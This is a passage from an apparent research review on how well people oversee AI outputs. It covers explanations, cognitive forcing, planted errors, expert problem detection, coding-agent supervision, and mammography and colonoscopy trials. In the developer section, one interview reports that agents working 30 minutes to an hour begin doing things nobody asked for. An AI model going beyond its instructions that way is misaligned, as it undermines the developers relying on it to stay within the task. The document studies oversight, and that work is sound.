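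Seeing the formula did help the researchers, who used its large figure for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice. A developer or safety team with time to study a model may therefore benefit from the same details that distract someone pricing a single apartment.

Explanations of medical images have done little better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

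These explanations exposed the bias to anyone who could interpret them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to recognize the bias, a clinician who sees a highlighted patch has to conclude that the AI is relying on an irrelevant feature, not that it has detected something she missed.

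When the AI is good, highlighting the image regions that influenced its prediction may add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and highlighting. The last increase was not statistically significant.

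### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results are disappointing because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but don't give the person who must accept or reject it an easy way to check whether it is right.

In their example, an AI claims that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. Without help, a person must either solve the maze herself or take the claim on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it runs through a wall.

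In terms of detection theory, a drawn path raises sensitivity because a wrong path looks different from a right one, which separates the curves of suspicion for right and wrong outputs. A list of the factors behind a prediction often looks much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. If the list makes every output slightly more convincing, both curves shift toward less suspicion by the same amount, which has the same effect as raising the criterion.

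The maze example also shows the limits of this remedy. As Fok and Weld note, a faulty path doesn't prove that no good path exists. And if the AI claims that the maze has no solution, it can't draw a path to support that claim.

The head-scan software has the same gap. It can outline a suspected bleed for the radiologist to check, but when it clears a scan it has nothing to outline, so she has to search the whole scan. In the earlier example, the software reported 140 bleeds, 40 of them wrongly, and cleared 860 scans, 10 of them wrongly. Outlines could help her catch the 40 false reports but not the 10 missed bleeds, which are probably more dangerous.

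Outlines wouldn't save her much time either. If a full reading takes two minutes and checking an outlined region takes 20 seconds, she could check the 140 reported bleeds in about 47 minutes instead of nearly five hours. But the 860 cleared scans would still need full readings, which would take almost 29 hours. An outline also only shows her where to look, so she still has to be able to tell whether a grey crescent is blood.

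Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the human and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. The sorting may have been biased, because the experiments' results were already public and it is easier to call an explanation checkable when you know that it worked.

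*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites more direct evidence from five studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI.

### Recommendations, hypotheses and reasoning traces

An AI can also help people examine a question without recommending an answer. Michaela Benk and Tim Miller compared this approach with AI recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, published in March 2026. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI, three saw recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, and the fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

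| Help from the AI | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

A negative figure means people accepted a theme on weaker evidence, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

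In this experiment, a "hit" meant finding a theme that was present, not catching an AI error. The results therefore describe how people judged the words, and assessing how well they judged the AI would require looking separately at the cases it got wrong.

The advantage of having no recommendation is also less certain than it appears in the table. The difference between −0.09 and −0.19 could easily be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.06, but the difference from the explained recommendation is less likely to be. With only 20 judgements per person, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in sensitivity. People who explored the evidence themselves took 48.5 seconds per case, about two thirds longer than those who received only a recommendation.

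AI systems that work in several steps often supply a trace, an account of what they claim to have done. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of traces on people overseeing restaurant recommendations. When the reviews carried no labels, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80 per cent with no trace to 70 per cent with the most elaborate one, entirely because they rejected more correct recommendations. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones appears not to have declined, since d′ was 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the most elaborate one, although near-perfect catch rates make these values rough. Over the same range, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, which indicates a stronger tendency to reject recommendations.

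Whether a detailed trace is worth having depends on how common errors are. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are wrong, the trace is worth having only if missing an error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5 per cent are wrong, and the catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, missing an error would have to be about 285 times as bad.

Because the overseers were language models, the experiment doesn't show that traces make people more suspicious. The apartment experiments suggest the opposite, since people who saw more detail corrected the model less. The experiment also doesn't show that people would catch nearly every planted error. The language models evidently used the review that exposed the flaw, but a person with a long queue might stop at a trace that lists every criterion as passed.

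### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements, and designers of AI systems have borrowed the idea under the name cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the pictures.

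In the two ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

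| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient more than three times as often with cognitive forcing as with ordinary explanations. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing made no real difference, which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right.

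That small loss could matter a lot with a more accurate AI. If forcing gains 19 percentage points on wrong suggestions and loses 5 on right ones, overall accuracy stays the same when about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. Below that error rate, forcing lowers accuracy, though it may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are serious enough. The 5-point loss is uncertain because it is based on rounded averages and an overall difference that was not significant.

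A rough estimate from the same figures, counting every departure from a right suggestion as a false alarm, is that forcing raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered c from about 0.5 to 0.2. So people probably objected more readily, and they may also have become slightly better at telling when to object, though their sensitivity was very low with or without forcing.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Across the designs with AI, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. An employer who picks the interface that staff prefer could therefore end up with the worst one for catching errors.

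Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing works only for people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised those people's share of fully correct answers, which required choosing a replacement ingredient, from 2 to 11 per cent. The rise among the others, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to replace, from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others.

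Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound trial either. This may be because forcing can only bring out knowledge people already have. The online workers could see the ingredients on the plate, but no one can tell by looking at a psychiatric patient whether he will become violent.

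### Confidence, planted errors and feedback

If an AI is less confident when it is wrong, showing its confidence gives the overseer new evidence and should raise her sensitivity. A general warning that the AI may be mistaken can't do that, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

Experiments support the second point more clearly than the first. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. When people saw a confidence score for each case, they accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

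Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can make their oversight worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words or fragments from which a language model builds its text, increased agreement with the AI without improving error detection. Marking uncertain relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the marks as a complete list of what needed checking, which would leave out any error in text the AI rated as certain.

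Organisations can also plant known errors among the real cases, to keep overseers alert and to measure how many they catch. In the research on rare targets, the bursts of frequent targets seemed to work by changing people's criterion. To see how large this effect could be, suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs from a hospital's AI system are wrong, and an overseer with a d′ of 2.49 uses the best criterion for that rate, counting misses and false alarms equally. The hospital then plants 50 more errors, and she adjusts her criterion to the new rate.

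| | Best criterion | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real errors in 1,000 outputs | 1.85 | 27% | 1 of 990 |
| 10 real and 50 planted errors in 1,050 outputs | 1.13 | 55% | 9 of 990 |

She now catches twice as many of the real errors, though she is no better at recognising one. The hospital can also estimate her catch rate much more precisely, because it has 60 known errors to measure against instead of 10. But this is her rate while the hospital is planting errors, and it may fall back towards 27 per cent if the planting stops. The figures also assume that planted errors resemble real ones.

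Feedback can tell an overseer how often the AI has been wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. Knowing the recent error rate could therefore help an overseer adjust her criterion after drift, but to recognize which of the next day's outputs are wrong, she would need to see the errors she had missed.

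There is little evidence on whether such feedback raises sensitivity. Benk and Miller gave their participants feedback on the first ten cases, and every group's sensitivity was higher on the next ten. But every participant received feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice alone.

### What human-AI pairs gain and lose overall

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

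People working with an AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks. The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both of the tasks described below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
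| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This matches Bainbridge's worry about an operator who supervises a computer that makes better decisions than she does. An upgrade to the AI could therefore cause a previously useful overseer to lower the accuracy of the whole system, even if her own ability stays the same.

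Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in this analysis. This suggests that explanations in general do not help much, but the experiments varied so widely that the average could hide a few kinds that do, such as explanations that people can check.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over working alone was larger when the AI provided explanations.

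An explanation can produce that gain without helping anyone detect an error. If a person is right in 60 per cent of cases and the AI in 80 per cent, an explanation that persuades her to accept all the AI's answers will raise her accuracy to 80 per cent, but she will no longer catch any of its errors. The better test is whether explanations help the person and the AI together outperform the AI alone, and the researchers report no such benefit.

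They did find better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The combination outperformed people alone, and also outperformed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These comparisons are exploratory and don't establish cause. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. If the finding holds up, staff might contribute more by handling the parts of a case they judge better than the AI does, instead of approving or rejecting the AI's finished answer.

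## Interviews and fieldwork on how experienced people notice trouble

Researchers who plant errors can count how many an overseer catches, but they seldom learn what first made the overseer suspicious. In interviews and fieldwork, researchers ask people about problems they noticed early, or watch them at work, and so learn about cues that no experimenter would have thought to plant. These methods don't show what share of problems people catch, because people can't report the ones they missed.

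### A nurse walks past an incubator

In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned that events are going wrong. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with neonatal nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fire commanders and others, and added eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. For an earlier version of the work, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) had picked out 52 incidents that involved detecting a problem.

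An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee in a neonatal intensive care unit. Near the end of a shift, she walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. She saw from the chart that its temperature was unstable, and that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee thought the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

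The trainee had noticed the baby's temperature fall over four readings in a row and had turned up the heat in the incubator because she thought the baby was cold. The experienced nurse considered the readings together with the baby's skin and the bleeding, and took them as a sign that the baby was ill.

### Whether people add up discrepancies

In a model Cowan published in 1986, a person notices differences between what she observes and what she wants only once they have built up past a threshold. She then decides whether she has a problem.

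Klein and colleagues object that this leaves out the hard part, which is recognising a discrepancy. The trainee could probably tell mottled skin from normal skin, but she had no other account of the baby's condition that would have made the difference matter. The experienced nurse knew what a baby with sepsis looks like and was watching for one. On this view, detecting a subtle problem means *reframing* the situation, or replacing one account of it with another. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, since some signs are clear only to a person who is already worried, yet those signs are her grounds for worrying. They suggest that noticing the sign and changing one's account may be a single mental act.

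The case for reframing is strongest when the cue is something that did not happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraqi forces had fired a missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew, but noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting a missile, and correctly concluded that the report was probably wrong. People notice a missing message only if they expect one, which may be why it was so hard to train the students in Skitka's experiments to notice events that their automated aid had failed to announce.

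But the two accounts are less opposed than Klein and colleagues imply, because accumulating evidence helps people only once they have the right explanations in mind, and reframing describes how they come to have them. Wald's running tally, the purest form of accumulation, works only if the inspector knows which two explanations to compare. Suppose a falling temperature is three times as likely in a baby with sepsis as in a healthy one. Four falls in a row are then 81 times as likely, if each counts as separate evidence, and a nurse weighing sepsis against health should be alarmed. But if a cool incubator produces falling temperatures as often as sepsis does, she can't tell from the same readings whether the baby is cold or ill. A trainee who thinks only of cold could record falling temperatures all night and come no closer to suspecting sepsis.

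The accounts make different predictions about someone who has already explained away several small oddities. If discrepancies simply add up, she should be close to raising the alarm. Klein and colleagues predict that she will be more committed to her original view, so even conclusive evidence will affect her less than it would have without the earlier oddities. They didn't test this. The heart-sound experiment is loosely consistent with their prediction, since physicians who judged first lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the failing AI. But everyone in that experiment saw the AI decline in steps, and a proper test would need a second group whose AI failed all at once.

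Klein and colleagues also suspect that people who receive a computer's assessment will detect trouble later than people who form their own. They cite experiments in which people missed flaws in solutions that a machine proposed, but handled difficult cases better when the machine criticised their own solutions. The heart-sound experiment counts somewhat against this, because giving their own judgement first did not help people. But a judgement of one recording is much less detailed than the assessment a nurse builds up over a shift.

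### What experts can't report

Klein and colleagues treat the incidents as a source of hypotheses, because people's memories can be distorted. They did not count how often each kind of detection occurred. In detection theory, false alarms matter as well as correct detections, but interviews about memorable incidents turn up very few of them. The experienced nurse could have fetched a doctor for twenty healthy babies that year without the interviewers hearing about it.

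Another nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. A test strip put the level between 45 and 90, above the critical threshold of 45. She didn't believe it, repeated the test several times and finally asked a laboratory worker to check. The true level was 25. She had trusted her own explanation of the baby's symptoms over an instrument, as an overseer of an AI sometimes must. If the level had been 80, the same persistence would have looked like what Klein and colleagues call fixation, in which a person holds on to a mistaken explanation and dismisses the evidence against it. They think experts may be especially prone to fixation because they are better at explaining away inconvenient data. In control rooms and similar settings, newcomers often spotted problems that the existing team had explained away.

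People also know only part of what alerts them. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteers showed bodily signs of anxiety about risky choices before they were aware of the risk. When experts describe their cues afterwards, they may turn a vague impression into a neat list. A hospital training course or dashboard based on that list could leave out what alerted the nurse.

### From one person's suspicion to an organisation's attention

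A suspicion is of little use until somebody acts on it. In a third case from the same unit, a nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby. Within one shift she suspected seizures, and she told the charge nurse, but the doctors disagreed. The tremors grew stronger and more frequent, but she could not persuade a physician to order tests until the third night. The tests revealed a severe bleed.

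Involving more people can help detect trouble. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* explains that a team can attend to a wider range of cues than any one member and bring different expertise to them, though teams also have weaknesses. Patients and relatives see things that staff do not, and *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* argues for treating their experiences as early warnings about a whole organisation as well as complaints about their own care.

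In *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, Macrae argues that the main obstacles to detecting problems early are organisational and cultural. Detection depends on which information people routinely notice and pass on, and above all on what they assume and ignore. He proposes that hospitals and regulators actively uncover fleeting signs of their own ignorance, keep an up-to-date list of the specific failures they fear, and publicise what they learn about risks across the health system. He also wants hospitals to spot workarounds before small risks spread.

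For the head-scan software, one specific fear might be that it attaches a finding to the wrong patient. Writing this down gives a radiologist an explanation to consider when a result looks odd, which is what the trainee nurse lacked. A list can't cover failures nobody has imagined, so a department might also ask each radiologist once a week for an output that puzzled her, whether or not it was wrong.

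The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe similar habits, which they call mindful organising. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* describes people in such organisations as preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify their interpretations and sensitive to day-to-day operations, which helps them anticipate trouble. To contain trouble once it has started, they commit to resilience and defer to whoever has the expertise.

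Weick and Sutcliffe's example of the opposite is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where infants were dying unnecessarily during heart surgery. *Ruptures as Imagined and Theorized* recounts how clinicians there dismissed the statistics by saying that they had the most complex cases. The excuse was effective because it could have been true. A radiology department could explain a rise in its AI's errors the same way, and it could test that explanation by comparing error rates on cases of similar difficulty.

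Warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. According to *Beyond metrics?*, disasters typically follow an incubation period in which people ignore or misread them. Suppose that a department's staff notice 400 oddities in their software's output in a year, and one leads to serious harm. Investigators who start from the harm will find that oddity and report that somebody had seen it. But the staff faced all 400, and spending an hour on each would have taken one person ten working weeks. Studying disasters alone can't show how useful a small anomaly is as a warning. Somebody would also have to record anomalies as they arise and count how many come to nothing.

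### Radiologists who questioned the AI, and those who did not

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three groups of radiologists at a major US hospital. One group used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, another to diagnose lung cancer, and the third to assess bone age. In all three groups, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

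Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked the AI's results into their final judgements. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*, comparing the AI's claims with their own and trying to reconcile any differences. This took considerable effort from people who were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two groups either regularly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

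Ignoring the AI and accepting it have the same effect on oversight, because in both cases a disagreement does not prompt the radiologist to find out whether they or the AI is wrong. All three groups nominally had a human in the loop, so a hospital that checked only for a radiologist's signature could not have told them apart.

The study doesn't establish that interrogation makes diagnoses more accurate, since a radiologist can engage closely with an AI and still accept its mistake. It also covered only three groups in one hospital, which is too few to show why only one of them practiced interrogation. The task may explain part of the difference, since a disagreement about a spot on a lung scan may be easier to settle than one about a child's bone age.

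### Graders who slipped back into grading

People new to oversight may not know what the job involves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Participants in all four groups began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. One psychologist knew the task was to oversee the AI, but the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits. On reflection, all the groups preferred to check a subset, favouring unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. This was a guess, and if it was wrong, most of the errors would go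 unchecked.

Feelings also affected what people wanted to check. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience. Overseers who follow such feelings will correct harsh marks but not generous ones. In detection theory terms, they apply a different criterion to each kind of error. This may be reasonable if failing a student unfairly does more harm than marking one too generously, but their employer should know about it.

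The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual tests so that users would not slip back into grading. All four groups included ways to sort or cluster the answers. One added a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share strange answers, mainly for fun, though seeing odd cases from several people side by side might also help them spot a pattern. Groups also asked for the AI's confidence scores, which have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. Faas and colleagues recorded what participants did and wanted, but did not measure what share of the wrong marks they would catch with these interfaces. The participants were young and had hardly ever used AI for grading.

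### Developers and their shortcuts

In their daily work, software developers now oversee AI agents that plan and carry out programming tasks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

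The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, drafted a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the pieces were small, so a developer could wait for the result. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how people oversee an agent that works alone for hours.

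When developers did notice trouble during a run, they relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long running time or too many turns in the conversation. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Klein and colleagues describe this kind of cue, a departure from what an experienced person expects. A developer can notice it without understanding the code, but it doesn't reveal errors that an agent makes quickly. Another developer found that correcting an agent midway rarely worked and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

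Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to cope. The last column of the table gives an example of an error each could miss.

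| Shortcut | What it saves | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | Reading the code | A step where the agent departed from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | A fault that no test covers |
| Skim the code, the summary or the agent's stated reasons | Reading closely | A small mistake in code that looks ordinary |
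| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | Learning the subject | A mistake that only a specialist would recognise |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but some are easier to defend than others. Tests are independent evidence if a person has checked that they capture what the software should do, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code. A plan is weaker evidence, because it comes from the agent under review. The most worrying adaptation is trusting the agent in areas developers don't know well, because those are then the areas they check least. One developer reviewed every line of a feature, found that they "looked legit", and shipped it, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier.

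Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with two human reviewers, agreement is useful only to the extent that the agents don't tend to fail on the same tasks.

The developers checked code more closely, and gave agents less autonomy, when an error would matter more. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents run almost freely on prototypes.

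Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, interpret the shortcuts more pessimistically. They extend Bainbridge's point about unused skills to oversight, arguing that people's ability to question an agent's work declines as they rely on the agent. They want developers of agents to build in pauses for thought, and employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. The interviews give this argument limited support. Passi worked on both papers, so the argument is not an independent reading of the interviews, and 17 people's descriptions of their habits, collected in a single summer, can't show whether their skills were declining. Researchers would have to test the same developers repeatedly over months of working with agents to find that out.

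## Records from clinics and software agents in use

The developers in those interviews could describe how they checked an agent's work, but not how many of its mistakes they missed. Hospitals and software companies have records of thousands of people who use AI in their ordinary jobs. Records of what people accepted or rejected are of little use for judging their oversight unless somebody later finds out whether they were right. Breast screening is one of the few fields where this happens routinely, because a cancer that everyone missed often causes symptoms within a few years.

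### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images. The researchers recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden and randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

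Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* reports early results in which AI support reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 per cent, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers without an increase in false positives. If workload means the number of readings, the average examination had 1.12 readings instead of 2, so about one in eight examinations still went to two radiologists.

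Screening can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones. To test whether it missed fewer, the researchers had to wait for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

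| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(Doctors call the fourth row sensitivity, but in detection theory it is a hit rate, and the signal is a cancer rather than an AI error.)

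The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. Scimex describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

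The rise in the share of cancers found, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. So AI-supported screening found about 77 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random, about the same number in each should have had cancer at the start. Most of the 77 extra cancers must therefore be ones that would not otherwise have been noticed within two years. Some would have grown and been found at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes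 or cost-effectiveness, and that its results may not apply to other technologies or to radiologists with different experience.

MASAI is still the best evidence that people can spend much less time checking without a detectable increase in serious misses. Most of the time saved came from examinations that the AI rated low-risk. At least one radiologist still read each of those, so the trial did not test what happens when no radiologist reads them. In comments reported by AJMC, Gommers suggests that AI could relieve pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical tasks.

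The results also describe the radiologists and the AI together, so they don't show how often a radiologist caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist reads her scan instead of two, and the low score may reassure that radiologist. Some of the 82 interval cancers may have been missed this way. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare the AI's scores with the radiologists' decisions for those women.

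Most screening programmes would struggle to use interval cancers as a warning that their AI was getting worse. A programme that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 16. If its AI and radiologists began to miss 30 per cent more cancers, there would be about 21, but chance alone would produce 21 or more about one year in eight. The programme would also have to wait up to two years for the count.

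### When the AI is switched off

MASAI did not measure whether radiologists who had worked with the AI could still read as well without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined that question for endoscopists in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists look for adenomas, benign growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspected ones on the video as they work.

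Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021, then used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

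This result is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, and it comes from experienced doctors with real patients. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes at the same time. The endoscopists may have been busier in the second period, or seen healthier patients.

The second possibility is hard to dismiss because an adenoma detection rate counts only the patients in whom the endoscopist found an adenoma, and the number of missed adenomas is unknown. Suppose that 40 per cent of the earlier patients had an adenoma and that endoscopists found one in 71 per cent of those. If only about 32 per cent of the later patients had one, the detection rate would fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent with no loss of skill. Such a large change in patients would be surprising over so short a time, but a smaller one could explain part of the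 drop.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The endoscopists may instead have changed their habits. Someone used to a marker on the screen may search less actively without one, just as the students in Skitka's experiments missed events that their aid did not flag. Retraining would be the natural response to lost skill, but regular examinations without AI might be enough to restore a habit. A better study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen hospitals and compare unassisted examinations there with those at the other hospitals over the same months.

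The result matters even to a hospital that never expects to switch its AI off, because endoscopists who search less thoroughly on their own are also less likely to catch what the AI misses.

### Monitoring after installation

Hospitals can learn about such changes only if they keep monitoring the software after it goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

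Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live goes well beyond the finding, because a hospital may have a monitoring committee that isn't mentioned in the published study. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, found that studies often reported staff involvement inconsistently and selectively. Yesil doesn't name the review of 12 studies or explain how its researchers chose the studies, so it is hard to know how typical they are. Even if they were a random sample, finding formal oversight in none of the 12 would be compatible with formal oversight in as many as 22 per cent of deployments.

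Other sources support a more modest version of the claim. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring after deployment. But they contained little mature evidence from systems in routine care, and few standards existed for what to measure or when a change should trigger action. El Arab and colleagues caution that the reviews may share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent findings would be. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

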